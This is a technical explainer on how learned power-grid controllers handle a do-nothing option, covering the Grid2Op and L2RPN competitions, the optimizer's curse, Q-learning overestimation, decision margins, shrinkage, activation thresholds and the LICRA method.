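# Do-nothing actions in learned controllers for power grids and other critical infrastructure

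## What does a grid controller do when it does nothing?

When an automatic controller takes a do-nothing action, it sends no new command to the equipment. Researchers who train software to run power grids deliberately include this option, and most also design the controller to prefer it until a problem arises on the grid. Controllers for other infrastructure can have the same option, but most experiments so far have used simulated power grids, so this section starts with some grid engineering.

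Suppose a high-voltage line is carrying 92% of its maximum safe current. The controller can rearrange the connections inside a nearby substation, order power stations to change their output, or wait five minutes and check again.

### What can go wrong on a line at 92%

The 92% is the line loading (ρ = 0.92), which is the current on the line divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1. The limit is thermal because current heats the line and makes it sag. A line that sags far enough touches the tree below it and can start a fire, as the beginners' tutorial *1 Power Grid 101 notebook.ipynb* explains. Grids therefore have protection devices that measure the current and automatically disconnect the line if the current stays over the limit for a set time.

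Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it but can overload others. Nobody can direct power from a particular generator to a particular customer, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in their survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. Power spreads over all available paths, so when one line is disconnected, the others pick up its share. If that overloads another line, protection disconnects it too, and the process can repeat. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) identifies this chain, called a cascade, as the way real blackouts happen.

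At ρ = 0.92 none of this has started, but real operators usually work to a standard called N-1, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any one component. Under N-1, a line at 92% is already a concern if the failure of its neighbour would push it to 130%.

If the controller decides to act, the cheap option is a topology action, which switches a line in or out or regroups the connections inside a substation so that power takes other paths. Regrouping works because a substation has more than one busbar (the conductor that lines, generators and customers all connect to), and moving some connections to another busbar splits the substation electrically in two. A topology action costs next to nothing, since the breakers are already there. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, write that breakers can often survive tens of thousands of operations. Marchesini,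 Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they designed with grid operators, are slightly more cautious about wear and mention a debate over how often each component can safely switch. Choosing an action is the harder problem, because one substation with seven connected elements on a small test grid has 55 possible regroupings by their count, and a single substation on a larger grid can have more than 65,000.

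The expensive way to relieve the network is redispatch, which means ordering generators to produce more or less than planned. The operator has to pay the producers for the disruption, and a generator can change its output only at a limited rate.

### The decision as a learning problem

Five minutes later the controller has to choose again, on whatever grid its last choice left behind. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which has a state (what the controller observes), a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward, which is a number the designer attaches to each step. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the expected value of

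r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a test grid with 14 substations. Its state consists of 538 numbers, including flows, loadings, maintenance schedules and timers. Of the 273 available actions, 178 regroup a substation, 40 disconnect or reconnect a line, 24 redispatch a generator, 30 cut back wind or solar output, and one does nothing.

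They set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Each step lasts five minutes, so a penalty one day ahead counts for less than 6% of the same penalty now, even though the task lasts four weeks.

### The simulator and the competitions

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid. RTE built it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Entrants submit a controller, and the organisers test it on scenarios it was not trained on and score how cheaply it keeps the power on.

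The first edition, in 2019, used an earlier simulator, a grid of 14 substations and only topology actions. The 2020 edition used grids of 36 and then 118 substations and added redispatch. One track also had an opponent, a part of the simulation that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. That year's main competition drew more than 300 participants. The 2021 edition let the controller raise an alarm to call a human operator. For 2022, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues designed a round with batteries and almost no fossil fuel, described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), and it ran again in 2023. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) still uses the 14-substation grid, with 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each.

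Time moves in five-minute steps. Protection disconnects a line after a sustained overload, or immediately if the overload is extreme. After switching something, the controller may have to wait before it can act on the same equipment again. The numbers in these rules vary by source. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Parameters* lists the simulator's defaults, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020) gives the official rules for one track of that year's main competition, and some research papers, such as *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), use their own settings.

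| Settings | Overload steps allowed | Immediate disconnection above | Wait before changing the same substation | Wait before a disconnected line can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, defaults | 2 | 2.0 × limit | none | 10 steps |
| CodaLab, 2020 competition | 2 or 3 | 2.0 × limit | 3 steps | 12 steps |
| *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* | 2 | 1.5 × limit | 3 steps | 10 steps |

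I give the limit as "2 or 3" because it is two steps in the competition page's text and three in its parameter list. Some of the confusion may just be about how to count the steps. One part of the simulator's documentation has the line tripping after two steps over the limit, another has it tripping after more than two, and Li and colleagues describe the rule as three consecutive steps.

If the controller waits and the loading on the line rises from 92% to 103%, protection starts its count, but under either count the controller still has a step or two to relieve the line. The line would disconnect immediately only if its loading exceeded twice the limit. If the controller had regrouped the substation while the line was at 92%, the competition settings would have barred it from changing that substation again for the next 15 minutes.

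### What keeps running

Grid2Op, RTE's program, includes an agent (the literature's term for a controller) that does nothing at every step. Its short code builds an action from an empty dictionary, which represents an empty list of changes, and returns that action.

So here is the definition. A do-nothing action sends no new command for one step, while the plant's automatic controls and all earlier commands stay in force. In symbols, let c be the commands now standing (which breakers are open, which generators are running off their schedule) and let w be everything the outside world does, such as demand, wind and lightning. The next state is

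s′ = f(s, c, w)

where f includes protection and every other automatic device. An ordinary action changes c before the step runs. The do-nothing action leaves c alone, and w moves anyway.

A toy grid in *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (2021) illustrates the role of w. Every line can carry up to 100 MW. Immediately after the do-nothing agent's turn, the flows are unchanged. When the next production and consumption figures arrive, one line exceeds its limit.

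Earlier commands matter just as much, because they stay in effect when the controller does nothing. In the worked example in Grid2Op's *5 RedispathingAgent.ipynb*, the controller orders one generator up by 5 MW, and the simulator lowers two others by 2.5 MW each to compensate. The three generators stay at +5, −2.5 and −2.5 MW through the two do-nothing steps that follow, and they would stay there until the controller sent the opposite order. A controller that has done nothing for an hour may therefore have kept three generators off their schedules the whole time, adding to operating costs.

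The effect of doing nothing also depends on which controls are automatic. In L2RPN, as van der Sar and colleagues note, the simulator regulates voltage and balances generation with demand, so a controller that does nothing neglects neither. On a plant without automatic balancing, doing nothing would leave any mismatch for someone else to fix. Simulated grids also differ in whether they reconnect lines automatically. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration*, a line that protection has disconnected after a sustained overload apparently reconnects by itself after 50 minutes. Under the L2RPN rules the controller has to reconnect it, so the line stays disconnected if the controller always does nothing.

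### Things that look like doing nothing

To return the grid to its reference configuration, with every element back on its original busbar, a controller must issue a series of switching commands rather than do nothing. Grid2Op by default lets the controller change one substation per step, so undoing changes at four substations takes four steps. The controller that won both tracks of the main 2020 competition deliberately returned to the reference configuration whenever the grid looked safe.

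Repeating the last command also differs from doing nothing. If the last command was "5 MW more", a controller that sends it again requests another 5 MW, because redispatch orders in Grid2Op stand until an opposite order cancels them. If the command toggles a switch, sending it twice returns the switch to its original position.

Shutting down a grid is even less like doing nothing, because it means a blackout. Many other machines can be turned off safely, and for them stopping may be the cautious choice. L2RPN scores an immediate blackout at −100, the lowest possible score, and doing nothing at 0.

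The do-nothing action is a decision by the controller, which will make another in five minutes. It differs from handing over to a person, as with the 2021 alarm, which leaves the decision to that person.

A controller can also do nothing by accident. Grid2Op ignores malformed commands, such as an order to modify a load that doesn't exist, and its *03 Action.ipynb* describes the result as equivalent to doing nothing. The 2020 competition handled illegal commands in much the same way, including attempts to change a substation during its waiting time. Anyone who counts how often a controller "did nothing" must therefore decide whether to include these failed attempts, which affect the grid exactly as a deliberate choice to wait would.

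### Doing nothing all week

The competitions also measure other controllers against the do-nothing agent. Scores range from −100 to 100, with the do-nothing agent set at 0, and Serré and colleagues tell entrants that any positive score is already pretty good. RTE's *Source code for l2rpn_baselines.DoNothing.doNothing* labels the agent a lower-bound baseline, although controllers whose actions make matters worse can score below it.

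In a comment above the code for Grid2Op's do-nothing agent, RTE's developers write that, unlike in most reinforcement learning environments, "in grid2op, doing nothing is often the best solution."

This is a remark in a code comment, with no measurement to support it. The available evidence fits it, at least for single steps. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that overloads appeared 3% of the time when the organisers of the first competition ran the do-nothing agent on their 14-substation grid. The organisers had set the thermal limits so that some overloads would appear, so the 3% is partly a design choice. Serré and colleagues gave their example controller simple rules that first try reconnecting a line or doing nothing, and it uses the trained policy only if those rules fail. They did this because such rules keep the grid in order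 in most situations. Every competition entry after 2019 that van der Sar and colleagues describe has some version of this, usually an activation threshold, which is a line loading below which the controller automatically does nothing.

Doing nothing for a whole week is a very bad policy. The 2020 organisers estimated its cost on their test scenarios to be on the order of billions of dollars, because a blackout most likely occurs at some point. They had picked those scenarios by hand to cover a range of difficulty, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of doing nothing in an ordinary week on a real grid.

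## Why can doing nothing be safer than the action that looks best?

Over a single five-minute step, waiting can be better than every action on the controller's list, even when the controller's estimates rank waiting near the bottom. The main reason is statistical and applies to anyone who picks from many options using imperfect estimates. The other reasons depend more on the system being controlled, and each can instead be a reason to act under different conditions.

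### The best-looking action is usually overrated

Take the line at 92% again, and suppose the controller has 200 actions available besides doing nothing. It estimates how well each would turn out, perhaps with a neural network trained on past scenarios. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the controller picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is much too high.

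Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. In that field, consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one will be too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be an action's true value and e its estimate. Call the chosen action a and the truly best action b. Then e(a) is at least e(b), because the controller chose a, and v(a) is at most v(b), because b is truly best. Subtracting gives

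e(a) − v(a) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are right on average and b doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen action, therefore averages zero or more. This holds even if the errors are not independent or don't follow a bell curve.

The size of the overestimate depends on the options' true values and how the errors in their estimates are distributed. Smith and Winkler calculated it for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. They measured it in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of the error in a single estimate. On average, the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 standard errors better than it is when there are three options, and 1.54 better when there are ten. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.75 for 200 options.

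Adding the do-nothing action gives the controller 201 options. If all are equally good and estimated with the same independent error, each is equally likely to have the highest estimate. The controller therefore does nothing on average once in 201 steps, which is once or twice a day on a five-minute schedule. At all the other steps, it rearranges the grid without improving it.

When all the options are equal, as in this example, the controller's choice matters only because of breaker wear and the waiting time after each switch. But suppose each of the 200 actions is really two standard errors worse than doing nothing, and the controller knows the value of doing nothing exactly. Any one action has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than doing nothing, yet the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 99%. This controller makes things worse at almost every step, even though it estimates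 an improvement each time.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were spaced Δ apart. Their original simulation of this case was faulty, and in their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) the overestimate shrinks much more slowly as Δ grows. When Δ is one standard error, the option that looks best is overestimated by 0.54 standard errors (the original paper reported 0.22) and is the right choice 73% of the time. When Δ is three standard errors, the overestimate is 0.07 standard errors and the choice is right 98% of the time.

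So the curse is worst on a quiet grid, where most actions change little, and mild when a line is at 130% of its limit and one action clearly relieves it. This is a decent statistical argument for an activation threshold, which switches the learned policy off when its top-ranked action is most likely to rank first because of estimation error.

### Q-learning feeds on its own overestimates

Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows. After each step it moves that number towards

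r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions available there. That maximum is the highest of many noisy estimates, so it is too high on average, and the update copies the excess into the value of the earlier state. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, describe the result as a positive feedback loop.

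*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) used roulette to show how Q-learning can overvalue actions. The learner had 170 ways to bet a dollar, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and the option of walking away for $0, which was the right choice. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced this to about $9.60, still far too high for a bet that loses money on average.

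The roulette result overstates how much Q-learning would favor acting over doing nothing on a power grid. Walking away from roulette ends the game, so its estimated value never includes the inflated maximum over later actions. A grid controller that does nothing faces another 200 actions five minutes later, so its estimate of the value of waiting is inflated in the same way as its estimates for other actions. Some bias remains in the current choice, because the controller compares a single estimate for doing nothing with the highest of 200 noisy estimates, which is likely to be too high.

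Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, trains two sets of estimates on separate experience. One set picks the next action that looks best and the other estimates its value, so an overestimate in the first is unlikely to recur in the second. The method can underestimate instead, but in roulette it got close to the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues tested versions of it with neural networks on 57 Atari games. Training two full sets of estimates reduced overestimation and raised the overall score, compared with the popular shortcut of training only one.

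This makes the learned values more accurate, but the controller still has to use them to choose an action. If all 201 options are equally good and it picks the one with the highest unbiased but noisy estimate, it will do nothing only once in 201 steps on average.

### How large a margin would have to be

The obvious fix is a margin, meaning that the controller acts only if an action's estimate beats that of doing nothing by some amount m. Suppose again that the 200 actions are truly no better than doing nothing, and that the value of doing nothing is known exactly. The controller stays put only if all 200 errors fall below m. With independent errors, the chance of that is the chance for a single error multiplied by itself 200 times, so

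chance of needless action = 1 − Φ(m)²⁰⁰

where Φ(m) is the probability that one normally distributed error is smaller than m standard errors. Setting the left-hand side to 5% gives m ≈ 3.47, or about 3.5.

A margin also blocks good actions. The right-hand column below shows how often an action would clear the margin if it were truly two standard errors better than doing nothing.

| Margin, in standard errors | Chance of acting when no action is better than waiting | Chance that an action truly 2 standard errors better clears the margin |
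|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 24% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 4.5% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 2% |

Small margins prevent few needless actions here. With a margin of two standard errors, the controller rejects half of the moderately good actions and still acts needlessly 99% of the time. A margin of 3.5 standard errors stops most needless actions but also rejects 93% of the moderately good ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a needless action is compared with missing a good one, which the designer has to express in money or reward.

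The required margin grows slowly with the number of actions. For the same 5%, it is about 2.6 standard errors with ten actions and about 4.8 with 65,000, the number of regroupings possible at one large substation. Better estimates help more, because halving the standard error halves the absolute size of the margin.

The controller usually has to estimate the value of doing nothing too. If that estimate is as noisy as the others, the margin has to rise from 3.5 to about 4.5, because underestimating that one value makes all 200 actions look better than they are. Laboratories have the same problem when they compare several compounds with a single control group, and University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* explains the statistical test designed for it. A designer with a simulator can remove most of the increase by simulating the do-nothing action more often than the others.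 With nine times as many runs, its standard error falls to a third and the margin falls to about 3.6.

### When the errors are shared

Errors on a real grid won't be independent. If the controller's demand forecast is too low, it will probably be too optimistic about many actions at once. Smith and Winkler expected related errors in business as well, since different plans for developing an oil field all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

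*The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values* (Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju, 2009) covers the case where every pair of errors has the same correlation κ. Each error is then the sum of a part that all the actions share and an independent part multiplied by √(1 − κ). The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which action looks best, so the expected overestimate is also multiplied by √(1 − κ). With κ = 0.75, this halves the overestimate for the best-looking of 200 actions, from the 2.75 standard errors expected with independent errors to 1.37.

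The effect on the margin depends on whether the do-nothing estimate shares the error. A bad demand forecast affects waiting as much as switching, so the error cancels when the controller compares them, and at κ = 0.75 the margin falls from 4.5 to about 2.3. If the model instead overrates switching in general but is right about waiting, nothing cancels, and the margin only falls from 3.5 to about 2.8. When this controller goes wrong, dozens of actions may look good at once, which an engineer could easily mistake for strong evidence that something should be done.

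All these figures assume that the designer knows the standard error. If the designer underestimates it, a margin of 3.5 estimated standard errors will be too small. Van Hasselt considered subtracting the expected overestimate directly, but noted that its size depends on the number of actions and on unknown probability distributions.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Let x be an action's estimated advantage over doing nothing, with standard error σ. Suppose that actions of this kind have an average true advantage of μ, and that their true advantages vary around it with standard deviation τ. If everything is normally distributed, the best guess at the true advantage is

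μ + (x − μ) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula moves the estimate towards μ, and moves it further when the estimate is noisy. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose the typical action is slightly worse than waiting, with μ = −1 and τ = 1. Action A has an estimated advantage of 3 with a standard error of 2, and action B has an estimated advantage of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. A looks twice as good as B, but after shrinkage A's estimated advantage is −0.2 and B's is +1.0. The controller should therefore take B, or do nothing if B isn't available.

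Shrinkage also sets a margin that the estimate x must exceed before the shrunken value is above zero. The margin is −μσ²/τ², which is 4 for action A and 0.25 for action B. If μ is zero, the margin disappears, because shrinkage then pulls positive estimates towards zero without making them negative. The formula therefore favours inaction only if the designer assumes that the typical action is worse than waiting. The Grid2Op developers' remark that doing nothing is often the best solution lends some support to that assumption, but it gives no number for μ.

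Unlike the 3.5, this margin doesn't depend on the number of actions, because the two serve different purposes. The 3.5 limits how often the controller acts when no action is worth taking. Shrinkage gives the choice with the best average result, provided that μ, τ and σ are right. Smith and Winkler showed that, in that case, the optimizer's curse disappears however many options there are.

Ben-Haim objects that these probabilities have to come from somewhere. Getting them seems manageable for a simulated grid, since the designer can start many runs from the same state, act in some and wait in others, and record the differences. It is much harder for a real grid, because the operator sees only the outcome of what the controller did. Some encouraging evidence comes from a different field, where *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) reports that shrinkage made step-by-step choices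 among many options more robust and more likely to find the best one.

### Actions that are slow to undo

Waiting can also be useful because the controller will know more in five minutes. Suppose demand is equally likely to rise or fall. If it rises, regrouping a substation now relieves the line, an outcome scored as +4. If it falls, the regrouping overloads a neighbouring line and the controller can't reverse it in time, an outcome scored as −3. Acting now scores 0.5 on average and never acting scores 0, so acting looks better.

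But the controller can also wait to see whether demand rises or falls. If demand rises, it regroups then, for a gain of 3 rather than 4, because the line has run hot for an extra five minutes. If demand falls, it leaves the grid alone. Waiting gains 1.5 on average, three times as much as acting now.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, restate the result that anyone who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue keeping the land undeveloped and will lean towards building immediately. This holds even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. The correction they derive is the difference between the value of later information if the land is left undeveloped and its value if the land is built on. In the grid example, the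 forecast is worth 1.5 to a controller that waited and nothing to one that has already switched.

The controller has to learn something useful while it waits, because delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved (OECD, *Quasi-option value*). Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the information arrives whatever one does. That is reasonable for demand and weather, but less so for how the grid responds to a rare switching action, which the controller may learn only by trying it.

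Most grid actions can be undone, though slowly, and the waiting times in the 2020 competition last an hour at most. A blackout is much closer to the permanent loss that Arrow and Fisher had in mind, so their argument applies most strongly to actions that might start a cascade.

A well-trained controller's value estimates may also include this benefit already. In Q-learning, the value of doing nothing includes the value of the best action available at the next step, and so includes the freedom to act later. If those estimates are accurate, a further bonus for waiting would count that freedom twice. Fisher and Hanemann's correction is for decision-makers who ignore future information. The nearest equivalent of such a decision-maker on a grid is a controller that simulates the next five minutes and takes whichever action scores best.

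The main objection is that waiting can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper about this case, which they call "the sin of omission rather than commission". If a regulator lets pollution into a lake for too long, another species can replace the trout, which may not return when the water is clean again. A regulator who controls the pollution early can relax the rules later, so here acting has the extra value. On a grid, a controller that waits while a line is overloaded may lose the line, along with every option that depended on it. The argument therefore supports whichever choice leaves more options open, which is probably waiting when the line is at 92% and demand is flat, but probably not at 105%.

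### Thin data on a rearranged grid

A learned controller is most reliable in states that resemble its training data. If those data come mostly from a grid in its usual configuration, each switching action moves the grid a little further from the states the controller was trained on. Just four substations with 55 possible arrangements each can be combined in more than nine million ways, so no training set will cover more than a small fraction of the possible configurations.

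Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a formula that shows what thin data cost. Suppose a situation can turn out in k different ways, and the controller has n independent records of it. With probability 1 − δ, the observed frequencies lie within a distance

√[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

of the true probabilities. If the outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the controller's estimate of the average score can be off by as much as this distance. Take ten possible outcomes and δ = 5%. With 1,000 records the possible error is 0.07, with 100 it is 0.22, and with ten it is 0.70, which is hardly better than no information.

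The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are less accurate than others, because the highest estimate tends to come from the actions with the largest errors. A controller might choose among 100 familiar actions whose estimates have a standard error of 1 and 100 unfamiliar ones with a standard error of 3, all truly no better than waiting. The best-looking familiar action will seem about 2.5 better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 7.5. The controller will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar action. Requiring every action to beat waiting by the same margin will be too strict for the familiar actions or too loose for the unfamiliar ones.

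However, the grid can change even when the controller does nothing. Storms and equipment failures alter it, and in a competition with an opponent, the opponent can disconnect a line at any moment. Doing nothing then keeps the grid in a state that may be just as unfamiliar to the controller, while a switching action might return it to a familiar one.

The premise about the training data can also fail. A controller that learns by trial and error in a simulator collects data only from the states its own actions lead to. If it switched constantly during training, its data may cover rearranged grids well but include little about what happens when it leaves the grid alone. Simeone's formula is also a general statistical result that was not derived from grid experiments, and it assumes independent records, but successive five-minute readings from one grid are not independent. I would therefore check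 which states the training runs covered before building in a preference for waiting.

### A better-known outcome

People usually plan in advance how a plant will run. A grid operator has a generation schedule, a demand forecast and a list of maintenance outages, and has normally checked that they fit together. If nobody intervenes, the grid should run roughly as planned. The effect of an unplanned regrouping is harder to predict. Simeone describes "safe" actions as default choices that give up the best possible performance in return for a predictable result.

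Knowing the outcome of doing nothing more accurately helps only if the controller takes uncertainty into account when it chooses. A controller that simply picks the highest estimate will do nothing even less often. When all 201 estimates were equally noisy, it chose to do nothing once in 201 steps, when error made that estimate the highest. If the value of doing nothing is known exactly, the controller chooses it only when the other 200 estimates are all too low, which practically never happens.

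A controller can account for uncertainty about an action's result through a margin, shrinkage or risk aversion. Simeone's risk-averse decision-maker ranks actions by the result they achieve with some high probability, such as 95%, rather than by their average. Suppose results are normally distributed, and waiting has an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while an action has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 3. A controller that compares averages would act. But 95% of the time, waiting gives at least −1.6 and the action gives at least −3.9, so the risk-averse controller waits. Some risk aversion seems sensible to me when the worst outcome is a blackout, though a reward that already includes the full harm of a blackout would account for part of it.

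The do-nothing action doesn't fully meet Simeone's description, which requires guarantees in every state compatible with what the controller observes. A grid at 92% might lose a line in the next minute and go into a cascade even if nobody intervenes. The plan is informative only while the day resembles the forecast. A controller is most needed after an unexpected outage, when the operator may know no more about the result of waiting than about the result of switching.

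The argument is weaker still for simulated grids. In the first L2RPN competition, for example, the organisers tuned the thermal limits to produce overloads, so the schedule was never a plan that an operator had checked and approved.

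## How is a do-nothing action built into a learned policy?

There are at least five ways to give a controller the option to do nothing. They differ mainly in what determines whether it waits: the learned policy, a fixed rule, a second learned policy, a simulator or a count of past records. Working grid controllers usually combine two or more of these. The choice also changes which data the policy trains on, and this change leads to many of the failures.

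### One more entry in the action list

The simplest design puts "do nothing" on the list of actions and lets the policy choose it like any other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) uses a list of 105 substation configurations and one explicit do-nothing action for the 14-substation grid. A neural network assigns each of the 106 actions a probability based on the state of the grid. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

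Besides the action labelled do-nothing, the list includes others that have the same effect. Each configuration on the list sets a substation to a particular arrangement. Each of the seven substations on the list is always in one of its arrangements, and choosing that arrangement again changes nothing. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) call this an implicit do-nothing action in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*. About eight of the 106 entries therefore leave the grid unchanged at any moment, so an untrained policy that picks at random would still try to switch something in more than nine steps out of ten.

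If nothing else limits the policy, it decides at every step and trains on every step. Its early training data will probably come from grids that its own random switching has disrupted. Later it faces the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the action with the highest estimated value to be one whose value is overestimated.

A learned controller can also fail in the opposite way, by never acting. De Jong and colleagues trained a network to copy an expert controller. For each generator, load and line end, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether to move it to the other busbar, and the controller does nothing if no number exceeds 0.5. An expert action moves only a few objects, so nearly all the correct answers are zero, and at first the network predicted zero for every object. They fixed this by cutting the weight of most objects outside the relevant substations to a tenth. They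 also removed every explicit do-nothing step from the training data, so the network learned almost entirely from moments when the expert intervened.

### An activation threshold

With an activation threshold, a fixed rule runs the learned policy only when the highest line loading reaches a set level. Manczak and colleagues report that this threshold is usually between 80% and 100% of a line's limit, and they use 95%. They describe the rule as a choice between two "options", the reinforcement learning term for behaviours that can last many steps. One option does nothing until the highest line loading reaches 95%, and the other tries to reduce the loading until it falls below 95% again.

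The rule can use the present loading or a forecast. To use a forecast, the controller simulates doing nothing for one step and compares the resulting loading with the threshold. This requires one extra simulation per step and gives five minutes' warning of any rise in demand that the forecast contains, but no warning of a lightning strike.

The threshold changes the learning problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next decision always comes one step later. Here the policy might act at 14:00 and not get another turn until 22:00. Mathematicians call this a semi-Markov decision process, because the time between decisions varies and depends partly on the action. If k steps pass before the policy's next turn, the reward for its action is

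R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

and a Q-learning update moves the action's value towards

R + γᵏ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state k steps later.

Leaving out the skipped rewards would be a serious mistake, because the learner would never learn to prefer a lasting fix to a brief one. Manczak and colleagues use a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher when the lines have more spare capacity. Suppose each step earns 0.7, γ is 0.99, and the grid is worth 50 whenever the loading returns to the threshold. An action that keeps the loading down for eight hours (96 steps) earns 43.3 over those steps, and adding 50 discounted by 96 steps brings its value to 62.4. An action that keeps the loading down for only one step is worth 50.2. A learner that threw away the skipped rewards and treated the policy's next turn as the next step would value both actions at 50.2.

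Designers must also decide which part of the controller gets credit for the quiet steps. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025), regional agents each propose a change and a coordinator picks one. The last agent picked receives the rewards from the quiet steps, even if the grid was quiet only because demand fell overnight, which adds noise to that agent's training. The regional agents can also propose doing nothing, so the controller can still choose not to act above the threshold.

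Manczak and colleagues say that the threshold improves learning a lot, since the policy doesn't have to learn what to do on a lightly loaded grid. But if an engineer later lowers the threshold from 95% to 85%, the policy will have to choose actions in states it never trained on.

The rule also considers only current line loading, so a line at 92% doesn't trigger a 95% threshold even if a neighbouring line's failure would push it to 130%. Once loading has fallen, the policy can't restore the grid's original configuration, so designers add separate rules for that. De Mol and colleagues restore it between 3 and 6 in the morning if a simulation shows that every line would stay below 90%.

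A threshold can also conflict with the policy's objective. One of de Jong and colleagues' rule-based experts picks the action that best prepares the grid for losing a line. That action often doesn't bring the loading below the 97% threshold, so the expert has to choose again five minutes later. It followed 36% of its actions with another at the next step, compared with 7.5% for an expert that minimised the highest loading. The extra actions did no visible harm, since the first expert completed every day and the second completed 99.7% of days.

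### A second policy that decides whether to act

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, learn the decision to act instead of fixing it by a rule. Their method, LICRA, trains two policies together. One, π, proposes an action, and the other, g, outputs yes or no. Every real action has a cost c, always greater than zero, and doing nothing is free. The value of a state s is then

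v(s) = max { R(s, a) − c(s, a) + γE[v(s′) | a], R(s, 0) + γE[v(s′) | 0] }

Here a is the proposed action, 0 is the null action, R is the reward before costs, and E is the average over possible next states. The left-hand term is the value of acting now, and the right-hand term is the value of waiting one step. In both cases the controller follows its usual policies afterwards. If acting is worth 58 before its cost and waiting is worth 55, the controller acts when the cost is 2 and waits when it is 4.

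This is a Bellman equation: it defines the value of a state through the values of the states that follow. Mguni and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly to any starting guess converges to the correct values, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They also show that acting is optimal in a state exactly when the value of acting now equals the best value from that state.

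A single policy with a do-nothing action and the same costs would have the same optimum as LICRA. Mguni and colleagues argue that LICRA is easier to learn because it first finds the states where acting is worthwhile and only needs to learn good actions there. An ordinary learner has to search the whole action set in every state, even to discover that it should do nothing.

At each training step, policy π draws an action and policy g draws yes or no to decide whether to take it. If g draws yes, the controller takes the action and stores the result, minus the cost, in π's memory. If g draws no, the controller takes the null action and stores nothing in π's memory. It stores the step in g's memory in both cases. At the end of each episode, each policy updates from its own memory.

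So π learns only from steps at which g let it act. If π starts out badly, g may learn to refuse its proposals, which would leave π with too little data to improve, so g would keep refusing. The convergence proofs cover a Q-learning version and simple linear approximations, but not the neural networks used in the experiments. The paper is also inconsistent about g's input. In the text, g observes the proposed action, but in the pseudocode its yes or no is drawn from the state alone, so g can't refuse a bad proposal and accept a good one in the same state.

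The results favour LICRA, though none come from a power grid. With the common learning algorithm PPO in both roles, it scored 26.4 in a portfolio task with a fee for each trade, against 19.6 for ordinary PPO. The scores were 2.63 and 0.24 in a driving task, and 58.8 and 49.8 in a simulated spacecraft landing. The driving result is probably weak evidence about grids, because acceleration in that task can take any value from −1 to 1, so an ordinary learner almost never picks exactly zero and incurs the fixed penalty for acting at nearly every step. The portfolio task is closer to a grid because its three choices include doing nothing, and LICRA's lead there is proportionally much smaller. According to one sentence in the paper, even the null action incurs a penalty in the tests, which would handicap the ordinary learners further if literally true.

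Mguni and colleagues also have a version with a fixed limit on the number of actions. The state includes the number of actions left, and the agent receives a large penalty once that number falls below zero. A grid operator could use this to enforce a daily limit on breaker operations.

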